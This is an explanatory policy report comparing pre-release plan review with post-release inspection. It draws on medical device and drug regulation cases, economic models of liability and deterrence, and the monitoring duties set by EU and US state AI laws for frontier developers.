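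### Announced audits and the PIP implants

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, showed a weakness of announced inspections. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its private auditor, the notified body TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a case brought by a German patient. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants checked.

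Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told French police that his staff had hidden evidence of the unapproved silicone from the auditors. The French regulator uncovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants by then. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013.

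The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. A company that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel. If it has invoices for only five tonnes from the approved supplier, the auditor should ask where the rest came from. But the court held that the law at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or look at business records. They had to do more only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

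The current Medical Device Regulation is stricter. It requires a notified body to audit the maker at least once a year and also to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The notified body must keep its plan for unannounced audits secret from the maker, and during them it must test a sample of devices or check the production process against the technical file. After the PIP scandal, the Commission had recommended more frequent unannounced audits, at least one every three years.

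If a company starts cheating at a random time between two unannounced audits five years apart, an average of two and a half years will pass before the next audit, and the cheating can continue longer if the auditors miss it. Unannounced audits also work only if the auditors check the right things. A surprise visit makes it harder to hide barrels, but PIP's invoices would have been informative even at an announced visit.

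In December 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the device rules so that notified bodies would make unannounced audits when they had a specific reason, rather than at fixed intervals. The European Parliament and the Council must agree before the rule can change. The proposal would save honest companies some disruption, but it would help little against a company like PIP, which for years gave its auditors no obvious cause for suspicion.

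### Complaints in the Philips files

In the United States, the FDA's own investigators inspect device makers. They examine production, design records and how the company handles complaints, then give the company a written list of the problems they observed. The agency then decides whether to take no action, leave the corrections to the company or take official action, such as sending a warning letter.

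In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing devices, many of them for people with sleep apnoea, because the foam that muffled their noise could break down and patients could inhale or swallow the particles. FDA investigators inspected the Philips Respironics plant in Pennsylvania from August to November that year and looked at what the company had known before the recall.

The inspectors found 14 tests or assessments from April 2016 to January 2021 that showed Philips was aware of the foam problem. A keyword search of complaints since 2008 returned more than 222,000 results, but this greatly overstates the problem because the keywords included ordinary terms such as "airway" and "black". A narrower analysis by Philips had found 1,254 related complaints from 2014 to April 2021.

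The FDA had received far fewer reports. From 2011 to April 2021, Philips submitted only 30 that it linked to the breakdown of the foam. Companies don't have to report every complaint, only deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Even so, the problem looked very different in the complaint files than in the FDA's database, and only someone with access to both could compare them.

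The inspection came after the recall, so it did not uncover the hazard. Inspecting the same files earlier might have led to an earlier recall, if the investigators had known which words to search for. A monitoring plan can make that search easier by naming the harms the company should look for in its complaints.

Manufacturers often report device incidents late. Everhart and colleagues (BMJ, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report. Of all the reports, 71% met that deadline and about 14% missed it, including 9% that arrived more than six months after the company learned of the incident. The other 15% or so had missing or invalid dates, and without them the late share was about 16%.

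Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could address much of the late reporting with a few inspections. But the database includes only incidents that manufacturers eventually reported. If a company never reported its complaints, an inspector would have to find those complaints in its files.

### Whether inspections predict recalls

Inspection findings and late reports measure compliance. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) came closer to measuring safety in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, which tested whether the results of FDA inspections at device factories predicted later recalls. They linked 4,767 inspections with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 factories between 2000 and 2006, according to Today's Medical Developments.

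Their statistical model estimated a factory's recall hazard, which is the chance that it will have a recall at a given moment if it hasn't had one yet. Inspection results reliably predicted this hazard overall, so FDA investigators could tell good factories from bad ones, at least to some degree.

Inspection results predicted recalls well on an investigator's first visit to a factory but much less well on later ones, Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever result the investigator gave. After an investigator's third inspection of a firm, the hazard of a recall was 57% higher, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. A factory with a 10% chance of a recall in a given year would then have a chance of about 15%.

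Ball thought investigators might become complacent, coming to trust the staff or checking the same things each time while problems develop elsewhere. The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). That implies about 500 recalls a year, but the sample averages about 410, so the estimate probably covers a different period or a wider group of factories.

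The estimate also assumes that familiarity caused the extra recalls, but the FDA did not assign investigators at random. It may have sent the same person back to factories with difficult products because that person understood them, and those factories might have had more recalls with any investigator. The FDA could test this assumption by assigning investigators at random for a few years, without inspecting any more factories.

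Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. Ball preferred them to counts of violations because recalls are hard to manipulate, and because fewer violations may mean either a better factory or a laxer investigator. But companies usually decide on recalls themselves, so a careful company may recall a product over a small fault while a careless one leaves a dangerous product on sale. An inspection that improves a company's complaint handling could therefore lead to more recalls at first.

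To measure whether inspections make factories safer, researchers would have to compare factories that the FDA inspected with similar ones that it didn't. Even if inspections perfectly predicted which factories will have problems, that wouldn't show that they make factories safer. These inspections also covered manufacturing, and an inspector who is good at spotting a badly run production line may be less good at spotting a badly run safety study.

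### Notice and the number of inspectors

The FDA used to announce inspections of foreign drug factories up to 12 weeks ahead, according to GAO. In January 2014 it began a trial in India of inspections with little or no notice. The share of inspections with the agency's most serious result rose by almost 60%, according to Katherine Eban's 2019 book *Bottle of Lies*. The FDA ended the trial in July 2015.

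The rise is consistent with companies having tidied up before announced visits. But the FDA did not randomly choose which factories would get notice, and Indian drug makers were already under suspicion after several scandals over falsified data. Some of the increase could have come from more aggressive investigators or a worse selection of factories. The trial also measured only what investigators found, so it does not show whether the drugs became safer. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad.

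Such visits and rotation both require staff. GAO reported in 2024 that the FDA had carried out 36% fewer drug factory inspections in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2019. In June 2024, 16% of the FDA's investigator posts were vacant. New investigators need long training before they can work alone, so the agency can't recover quickly even if it has the money.

The MHRA has similar limits. Its inspections fell from 32 in 2021–22 to 17 in 2022–23. Inspections of safety studies take longer than most, because inspectors have to visit both the company and the clinics, so doing more of them means doing fewer inspections overall. The MHRA also tried a programme for inspecting the contractors that do safety work for many drug companies, but decided it couldn't sustain it. It still examines contractors' work when it inspects their clients.

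### Randomised trials from other fields

The best evidence that inspections can reduce harm comes from outside drug and device regulation. In a 2012 article in Science, Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied workplace safety inspections in California. The state had randomly chosen some workplaces in high-hazard industries to inspect, so the researchers could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

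The workplaces were selected for inspection at random, so the result cannot be explained by inspectors choosing workplaces that were about to improve. The study also measured injuries rather than violations. But inspections of drug companies' safety databases are likely to have a smaller and slower effect on injuries, and one that is much harder to detect. A workplace inspector who sees an unguarded saw can order a guard, which protects the next worker who uses it. Correcting a drug company's database protects patients only if the database then reveals a harm and somebody acts on it.

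More inspections don't always help. In a study published in Econometrica in 2018, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. Those factories complied only slightly more. The researchers attributed the weak effect to poor targeting, because the extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. Random inspections can be an inefficient way to improve compliance, although they are good for measuring it.

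The same team had earlier tested the independence of private auditors in Gujarat. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves, as European device makers do. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did, according to their 2013 article in the Quarterly Journal of Economics.

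The researchers changed the auditing rules for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

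The trial tested these changes together, so it can't separate the effect of changing how auditors were paid from the effect of the repeat measurements. After PIP, the EU adopted unannounced audits and product testing, but device makers still choose and pay their notified bodies. Some audits are also harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company's procedures are adequate. But a second auditor can repeat some checks of a safety study, for example by counting the serious events in 50 patients' medical records and comparing them with the study database. The MHRA's inspectors found the missing events in essentially this way.

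## A worked comparison of what each check catches

The evidence on drugs and devices doesn't include a catch rate for plan review or for inspection, so any numerical comparison has to start from assumptions. Every input in the following example is invented, but the arithmetic is still useful for finding which inputs determine the result.

Suppose 100 companies each release one product with a monitoring plan. Thirty of the plans have a design flaw, such as a study too small to detect the harm, and 25 companies fail to carry out their plans, for a total of 55 faults. Before release, reviewers catch 60% of the design flaws, which the companies correct, but none of the failures to carry out a plan, because those haven't happened yet. Each year inspectors visit a random 20% of the companies and find 70% of both kinds of fault there, which the companies also correct.

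The chance that inspectors find a given fault in a given year is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The fault therefore has an 86% chance of lasting a year and about a 63.6% chance (0.86³) of lasting three.

| Checks | Arithmetic | Faults left after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 + 25 | 55 |
| Review alone | 30 × 0.40 + 25 | 37 |
| Inspection alone | 55 × 0.636 | About 35 |
| Both | 37 × 0.636 | About 24 |

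Inspection alone comes out slightly ahead of review alone, but the table counts only the faults left at the end. A fault that inspectors find in the third year has already left people unprotected for more than two years, whereas reviewers remove a flaw before anyone uses the product. Counting fault-years, with one fault lasting one year as the unit, takes this into account. Review alone allows 37 × 3 = 111 fault-years. If inspectors make their discoveries steadily through the year, inspection alone allows

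55 × (1 − 0.86³) / (−ln 0.86) ≈ 133

and both together allow about 89. Inspection alone has fewer faults left than review alone after about 2.6 years, but it takes about 5.7 years to catch up in fault-years.

### Where the ranking changes

After three years, review has removed 0.60 × 30 = 18 faults and inspection has removed 0.364 × 55 = 20. The gap is small enough that a modest change in any input reverses the ranking. Review alone leaves fewer faults if reviewers catch more than 67% of design flaws, if inspectors visit fewer than about 18% of companies a year, if an inspection finds less than 62% of faults, or if at least 34 of the 55 faults are design flaws.

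The least realistic assumption is probably that inspectors find design flaws as easily as failures of execution. Drug inspectors mostly check whether a company did what it promised. If an inspection finds 70% of failures of execution but only 20% of design flaws, the chance of finding a given design flaw each year falls to 4%. Inspection alone then leaves 30 × 0.96³ + 25 × 0.86³ ≈ 42 faults, five more than review alone. Review and inspection together leave about 27.

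The results also depend on how inspectors choose companies. If they choose at random each year, they visit some companies twice in three years and others not at all. If they visit 20 different companies each year, they reach 60 of the 100 and find 70% of the faults there, which leaves about 32 of the 55 faults undetected (55 × 0.58). The calculation for random choice also depends on a second visit having a fresh 70% chance of finding what the first one missed, but a second inspector who uses the same checklist may well miss the same fault.

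None of these changes gives a regulator a reason to drop one of the checks unless money, staff or time is short. Reviewers always remove some faults before release, and inspectors always find some of the rest.

### Products that last six months

Inspection is least effective when companies replace products quickly. A fault has a 0.86^0.5 ≈ 92.7% chance of lasting six months, so if the product goes off the market after six months, inspection alone leaves about 51 of the 55 faults. Review alone leaves 37, and the two together leave about 34.

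More frequent checks can make up for the short time. If every product gets a monthly check that finds 20% of the remaining faults, instead of a yearly inspection, 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the faults are left after six months, or about 14 without review and 10 with it. Monthly checks alone would match review alone at six months if each found 6.4% of the remaining faults. The 20% checks have a smaller advantage over review in total exposure, because all 55 faults are present in the first month. If each check comes at the end of the month, these checks alone allow about 203 fault-months, compared with 222 for review alone and 137 for both.

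The six-month figures are calculated as if every new product starts with new faults. But a company that uses the same staff, databases and procedures for each version will probably carry its faults over. If so, inspectors who find a broken reporting system during one version also fix it for the next, and the three-year table is the better guide. This matters for frontier AI developers, who release new models often but may keep much of their monitoring system.

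### What deterrence adds

So far inspectors have helped only at the companies where they find something. They can also change what other companies do. A company that cares only about money will carry out its plan if

chance of discovery × penalty > what it saves by not complying

With a 14% yearly chance of discovery and a fine of €1.2 billion, the expected penalty is 0.14 × €1.2 billion = €168 million a year. That gives a company a reason to comply if neglecting its plan would save it €100 million a year, but not if it would save €300 million.

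Deterrence alone can change the ranking. Suppose all 25 failures of execution are deliberate, and the companies' savings from them range evenly from zero to €420 million a year. The threat of a fine makes the 40% with savings below €168 million comply, which leaves 15 failures. After three years, inspection alone leaves (30 + 15) × 0.636 ≈ 29 faults, compared with 37 for review alone and about 17 for both checks together. Deterrence affects only deliberate failures, so it does little about a company that wrongly believes its study is running properly.

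The formula uses the penalty a company expects to pay, which may be far below the legal maximum. If one in ten discovered failures leads to the full fine and the rest to none, the expected penalty falls to €16.8 million. Drug regulators have rarely fined companies for monitoring failures, so companies may well calculate this way.

A short product life weakens deterrence when a company must pay for safety monitoring before release. Over six months, the chance of discovery is about 7.3% and the expected fine is about €87 million. If a monitoring system costs €120 million up front, that fine would not justify the cost, but the expected fine over three years (€437 million) would. The incentive to keep paying salaries hardly changes, because salaries for six months are half of those for a year.

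### When the company can't pay for the harm

In a simple economic model, the right penalty is the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay for it, so that the expected payment equals the harm. Schmitz (2000) derived this rule for lawsuits in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. If a failure would cause €500 million of harm and the company has a 14% chance of having to pay, the penalty should be about €3.6 billion.

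The rule stops working when the penalty exceeds the company's wealth, because greater harm then gives the company no additional financial reason to be careful. A company worth €2 billion can lose at most €2 billion, so its expected payment is at most €280 million, even if the harm is €50 billion.

Irreversible harm causes a different problem. A large enough expected fine gives a calculating company a reason to comply even when the harm can't be undone. But some companies will miscalculate or make mistakes, and the regulator then has to find the fault before it causes harm. Inspectors who find it afterward can punish the company and learn something for the next product, but they can't help the people affected. Whether the fault is gone on the first day therefore matters much more than the average discovery rate over three years.

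Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, set out when a regulator should rely on rules and when on lawsuits. In his model, a company spends x on care, has an accident with probability p(x) and causes harm h if it does. Society is best off if the company minimises x + p(x)h. But victims sue only with probability q, and the company can pay only up to its assets, y. It therefore minimises

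x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

and spends too little if q is below 1 or y is below h. Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

Shavell gave a numerical example in which the harm a company could cause ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. His figures fit an accident probability of e^(−x/10), where x is the number of dollars spent on care. A company that could cause $100,000 of harm should spend about $92, which makes the chance of an accident 1 in 10,000. If it has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, it expects an accident to cost it only $30,000, so it spends about $80 and the chance of an accident rises to 1 in 3,000. When companies have these assets and this chance of being sued, a uniform standard of $86.12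 works better than lawsuits. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of a lawsuit, lawsuits work better than the standard, and a combination works better still. The standard in the combination can be lower, at $76, because the more dangerous companies spend more than that to avoid paying damages.

Shavell's results don't carry over directly to plan review and inspection, because he compared payments after an accident with a standard that companies must meet to operate. Inspectors can penalise a company for a fault before anyone is hurt, so they don't need to trace an injury back to its cause. That makes inspection more useful than lawsuits for harms that are hard to attribute. But a fine is still limited by what the company can pay.

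*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies several factors in the choice between liability and regulation, including who knows more about the risk, ability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit and administrative costs. A frontier AI developer usually knows its model better than the regulator does, which is a reason to leave it some freedom and penalise bad results. If the worst harms could exceed the developer's assets, that is a reason for checks before release.

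### Why economists disagree about using both

Shavell's case for combining safety rules with liability depends on the penalty being too low. Schmitz showed that if courts set damages at harm divided by the chance of a lawsuit, and all companies have the same wealth, using both is never better than using the more effective one alone. Combining them can help when wealth varies, because rules control the companies that couldn't pay damages, while the threat of damages makes richer companies take more care than the rules require. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds that money only partly compensates for death or serious injury, which is another reason to combine them.

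Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied how uncertainty affects the care a company takes under a negligence rule, which makes it pay for an accident only if a court later decides it took too little care. The company doesn't know in advance how much care the court will require. Extra care makes an accident less likely, and also makes the company less likely to have to pay if one happens. If the company is only slightly unsure of the court's standard, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of being found liable, so it takes more care than is worthwhile. If it is very unsure, a little extra care barely changes that chance, so it takes too little.

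A minimum standard set in advance helps only in the second case. Kolstad and colleagues cited genetic engineering as a technology with great uncertainty about the line, and frontier AI is probably in a similar position today. They also found that the minimum should generally be lower than the ideal level of care, because fear of lawsuits leads companies to take more care than the minimum requires.

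Schmitz objected that their model gives no reason to have lawsuits, because its regulator knows the ideal level of care and enforces its standard perfectly, so it could just require the ideal. The objection is sound, but a real regulator has neither that knowledge nor perfect enforcement. Uncertainty about the standard also affects inspection. Without an approved plan, an inspector must decide afterwards what good monitoring would have been, and the company has to guess. An approved plan gives both something definite to check. If this raised the share of faults an inspection finds from 70% to 80%, the two checks together would leave about 22 faults in the three-year example instead of 24.

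### Releasing a product in order to learn

A regulator may learn more about a product from a year of use than from any review. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) works out when the regulator should wait for that information. If the company would go ahead either way, the regulator should block the product at the start only if it expects the product to do more harm than good and withdrawing it later would be too costly.

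Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a product is equally likely to bring society €100 million a year or to cost it €120 million. On average it loses €10 million a year. But after one year everyone learns which kind it is, and a good product then stays on the market for four more years. If withdrawing a bad product costs k million euros, the expected value of releasing it is

0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × (−120 − k) = 190 − k/2

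so release is worthwhile if withdrawal costs less than €380 million. If a developer lets anyone download a model, it can't recall the copies, and k may be unlimited.

The calculation assumes that the monitoring works. Let k be €100 million, and let m be the chance that monitoring exposes a bad product after the first year. If monitoring misses it, the product stays on sale for all five years and costs €600 million. The expected value of release, in millions of euros, is then −50 + 190m, so release is a mistake if m is below about 26%. Before a regulator allows a product on the market to learn about it, the regulator therefore needs to know whether the monitoring plan could detect the harm.

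Ottaviani and Wickelgren also found two ways in which companies may respond badly to later review. They may not propose a beneficial product for fear of having to undo it, or they may deliberately make it costlier to undo, as in the article's example of Facebook integrating WhatsApp with its own platform.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, studied approval, withdrawal and liability together. In their model, a company tests a product while everyone updates their estimate of the probability that it is good. Under the ideal policy, testing stops if the probability falls below one threshold, the product goes on sale if the probability rises above a second, and the product is withdrawn if the probability later falls below a third. A regulator might, for instance, approve at 80% and withdraw at 40%. Without regulation, the company would start selling at once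 and never stop, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

The best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If that share is small, liability works well because it makes the company bear the cost of a bad product. If the share is large, as Henry and colleagues think it is for drugs, liability would make companies give up on testing too early, so the regulator should drop it and set easier thresholds for both approval and withdrawal. They note that if the harm comes as a single event, liability gives the company no reason to withdraw the product after the damage is done, so the regulator has to order the withdrawal.

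The model's main limitation for monitoring plans is its assumption that information after release arrives at a fixed pace and is visible to everyone. A real company influences both by choosing what to measure and report. The case for easier approval is therefore weaker where nobody has checked that the company will produce the information.

### Fines that discourage companies from looking

A fine for harm can give a company a reason not to investigate. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, analysed whether companies should look for harms before release or regulators should do so afterwards, using AI as one example. In their model, a company can spend part of its resources on finding harms, but doing so lowers its product's chance of success. The regulator can investigate only after release and needs proof of harm to impose a fine.

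They found that if fines and bans are efficient after release, companies have no reason to look for harm beforehand. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so discovering the harm only gets the company fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes the harm, but the fine for a known harm then takes all the profit. To get companies to look for harm, the regulator has to accept some inefficiency, for instance by charging lower fines for large harms that companies disclose.

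The result is a reason not to penalise only bad news. It applies less to a fine for breaking a promise to monitor, because a company can avoid that fine by monitoring. The model also covers products that companies can't easily change after a harm is found, whereas an AI developer can often alter an AI model or restrict its use. Finding a harm is worth more to a company that can fix the problem and keep selling.

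### What the checks cost

Both checks take staff time. If a review takes 5 working days and an inspection takes 15, the three-year example needs 500 days to review 100 plans and 900 days to do 20 inspections a year. If products last six months, the 100 companies submit 600 plans in three years, and review takes 3,000 days. Reviewers could save much of this time by looking only at what changed since the last plan. Checking 100 products every month means 1,200 checks a year. If staff had the same 300 days a year that inspection took, they could spend only a quarter of a day on each check, so most of the work would have to be automated.

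Shavell pointed out that society pays for lawsuits only when harm occurs, but pays for regulation either way. Inspection has the same disadvantage as review, since most visits are to companies that would never have hurt anyone.

Review can also delay useful products. Suppose it delays each of the 100 products by two months, a total of 200 product-months. If the products stay on sale for three years, correcting the 18 flaws prevents 18 × 36 = 648 fault-months. The delay is worthwhile if the harm to society from one fault-month exceeds 200/648, or about a third, of a product's monthly benefit. If the products last only six months, review prevents 108 fault-months, and the harm from each would have to be nearly twice a product's monthly benefit. Review adds no delay if the regulator does it while assessing the product, as happens with drugs.

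Regulators may also take longer than they need to. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions others will judge once the results are known. In the model, the regulator limits or delays approvals even when it isn't waiting for new information.

Companies may also write plans to please the reviewer. If a third of the 18 corrections change only the wording, review alone leaves 43 faults instead of 37 and does clearly worse than inspection. But a company that expects inspectors to hold it to its plan has a reason to promise little. Each check limits a way of gaming the other, because reviewers can refuse a plan that promises too little and inspectors can find out whether a correction was real.

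It may help to have different people review plans before approval and inspect after release. *The public management of risk*, by Martimort, Hiriart and Pouyet, found in a theoretical model that separating the monitors who act before an accident from those who act after it makes later investigation more likely and helps prevent companies from capturing the regulator. An official who approved a plan may also be reluctant to report its flaws. But separation requires two groups of experts, which a regulator of a new technology may struggle to hire.

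## What AI law requires before release and allows afterwards

As of October 2026, no law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires developers to get a monitoring plan approved by a regulator or anyone else before releasing a frontier AI model. Developers have to write safety documents and either publish them or send them to an authority. In some places, an authority or a private auditor can later check whether developers kept the commitments in those documents.

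The EU comes closest to an exception. There, an outside body must assess some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, and it sees their monitoring plans during the assessment. This requirement applies to products with a particular use, such as recognising faces, but not to the frontier models they may run on.

| Law or accord | What the company writes | Who receives it, and when | Whether anyone must approve it | Who may check later |
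| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU high-risk systems that the provider assesses itself | A monitoring plan, as part of the technical documentation | Nobody automatically, but authorities can ask for it | No | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office if the system runs on the provider's own general-purpose model |
| EU high-risk systems that an outside body assesses | The same plan | The outside body, before release | The body must certify the system, but doesn't approve the plan separately | The same authorities and the outside body |
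| EU general-purpose models with systemic risk | Under the Code of Practice, a framework and a report on each model | The AI Office, normally by the time of release | No | The AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | A framework and a report on each new model | The public; incident reports go to the state | No | The attorney general, with no required audit |
| California, SB 813 | Nothing compulsory | Nobody | No | Independent verification organisations, if the developer volunteers |
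| New York, RAISE Act | A framework and model reports, much as in California | The public; incident reports go to the state | No | The attorney general, with no required audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A framework and a report on each new model | The public; incident reports and a disclosure statement go to the state | No | A private auditor every year from 2028, and the attorney general |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises about internal controls | No legal recipient | No | An outside auditor, by voluntary agreement |

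### The EU plan for high-risk systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes between models and systems. A model, such as a large language model, can do many things, while a system is a finished product that runs on a model. A system can count as high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

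The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that puts it on the market) to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must base this work on a monitoring plan. The aim is to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

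Article 72 requires less detail than the EU's device rules do. It doesn't require the threshold values that a device maker's plan must include, and it sets no deadlines. Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool promises to review 50 of the tool's decisions every quarter. This plan is active and systematic, so it may well comply, even though 50 decisions are far too few to reveal that the tool has become slightly less likely to shortlist women.

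The article also exempts providers from collecting sensitive operational data from law enforcement authorities. If a face recognition system used by police picks out the wrong people, the provider may therefore never receive the data that would reveal the error rate.

A compulsory template could have made the plans more specific, and the original Act required the Commission to adopt one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced the compulsory template with guidance that will include a voluntary one. The legislators wanted to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisations. But plans in different formats are harder to compare, and an authority supervising thousands of providers will need to compare them.

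The Commission's guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. A provider that needs agreements with its customers to get data may have to sign them before it knows what the Commission recommends. Makers of medical devices and some other regulated products have an easier task because they can add the AI elements to their existing surveillance plans.

### Who reads the plan before release

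Most systems that are high-risk because of their purpose are released without review by an outside body. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, prepares the technical documentation, checks the system against the Act's requirements and declares that it complies. The monitoring plan stays in the provider's files unless an authority asks for it.

Among these systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition and emotion recognition, can require an outside assessment. The provider may still assess its own system if it has fully applied the official EU standards. If it hasn't, or if the standards don't exist yet, it needs a certificate from a notified body, as makers of riskier medical devices do.

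AI systems in regulated products go through the assessment procedure for that product. A notified body that assesses an AI medical device under the device rules will also check it against the AI Act's requirements. If a product's rules let the manufacturer rely on standards instead of an outside body, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also applies standards that cover all the AI requirements. For machinery, the 2026 amendment instead requires the Commission to write AI requirements into the machinery rules, including ones that reflect Article 72, and these must apply by August 2028.

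The Act is less clear about how closely a notified body must judge the monitoring plan. The body examines the plan as part of the provider's documentation, so a missing plan should prevent certification. It also assesses the provider's quality management system, which must include arrangements for monitoring. But the technical requirements for certification are in a different chapter from Article 72, which requires the plan. A notified body could reasonably conclude that it only has to confirm that a plausible plan exists, not calculate whether the plan would detect a harm.

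The amendment made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for some of these assessments, those of high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and run on a general-purpose model from the same company. The Commission will delegate the work to notified bodies and can withdraw it from a body that does it badly.

Under this arrangement, the provider still pays the notified body, but the Commission assigns the work. This removes part of the conflict of interest found in device regulation. The Gujarat trial also stopped factories from choosing their auditors, but it combined this with other changes that the EU hasn't adopted here.

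A frontier developer could therefore face a review before releasing an emotion recognition product based on its own model, but it could release the model itself, which has far more uses, without a certificate.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Legislators had planned to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

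The status of Article 72 is confusing because the amendment postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but not the duty to monitor them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, treats the duty as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The better reading is that the duty has no practical effect yet, because until the classification rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor compliance with don't apply either.

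Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the amendment, one unit is enough to qualify, so a company that lawfully sells a single copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without a monitoring plan. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

The exemption will probably matter less for AI software than for machines, because companies update software often. But it gives a provider a reason to describe each update as minor, and perhaps to put off an improvement that would bring the system under the new rules.

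### Frontier models in the EU

Separate rules cover general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, meaning their capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm across the EU. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026.

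The law gives little detail on how to do this. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code writes a framework explaining how it will assess and control systemic risks in all its models. It gives the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of adopting it. The company also writes a report on each model, which the AI Office should normally have by the time of release. The company can submit the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version on time.

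Signatories also promise to monitor their models after release. The code suggests collecting feedback from users, setting up anonymous reporting channels and paying people who find faults, among other methods. Companies are supposed to give independent evaluators free access to their models and to update the report on their most capable model at least every six months.

These documents are closer to a drug company's monitoring plan than anything in American law is, because a public authority receives them around the time of release and they cover what the company will do afterwards. But neither document has to be endorsed, as the protocol of an imposed drug study must be, so a developer can release its model on the day it submits the report.

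The code is also voluntary. According to the amendment's preamble, such codes have limited legal effect, and signatories don't get a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. To show that they are meeting their duties, signatories can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A company that hasn't signed must show this in some other way.

### What the Commission can do after release

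The Commission can request the documents that model providers must keep, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the AI Office can also evaluate models, request corrective measures and impose sanctions. The AI Office can thus test the product directly, unlike a drug inspector who sees only the company's safety database.

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request three kinds of measures from a provider. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its general duties, such as keeping documentation. If the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider that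 ignores a request risks a fine.

The condition on the second measure could slow the Commission down. If a developer has stopped monitoring for misuse, the Commission may not yet have evidence that the model is dangerous. It could ask for documents, fine the developer for breaking its duties or evaluate the model itself, but it needs an evaluation before it can use Article 93 to request specific safeguards. The article doesn't attach the same condition to a withdrawal, which must be "necessary and appropriate".

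The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office stronger inspection powers over AI systems, but not over models. These powers cover most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a developer's chatbot. Officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. They may also order the company to preserve data, or to give access to the system and explain how it works, and they may bring in outside experts.

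The rules on models contain no comparable right to enter premises. If a developer's chatbot isn't a high-risk system, inspectors would enter to check other duties, such as whether the company tells people they are talking to an AI. The AI Office may use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act. Those purposes could include enforcing the rules on models, but the amendment doesn't settle whether officials may use a chatbot inspection to look into how the developer monitors the model.

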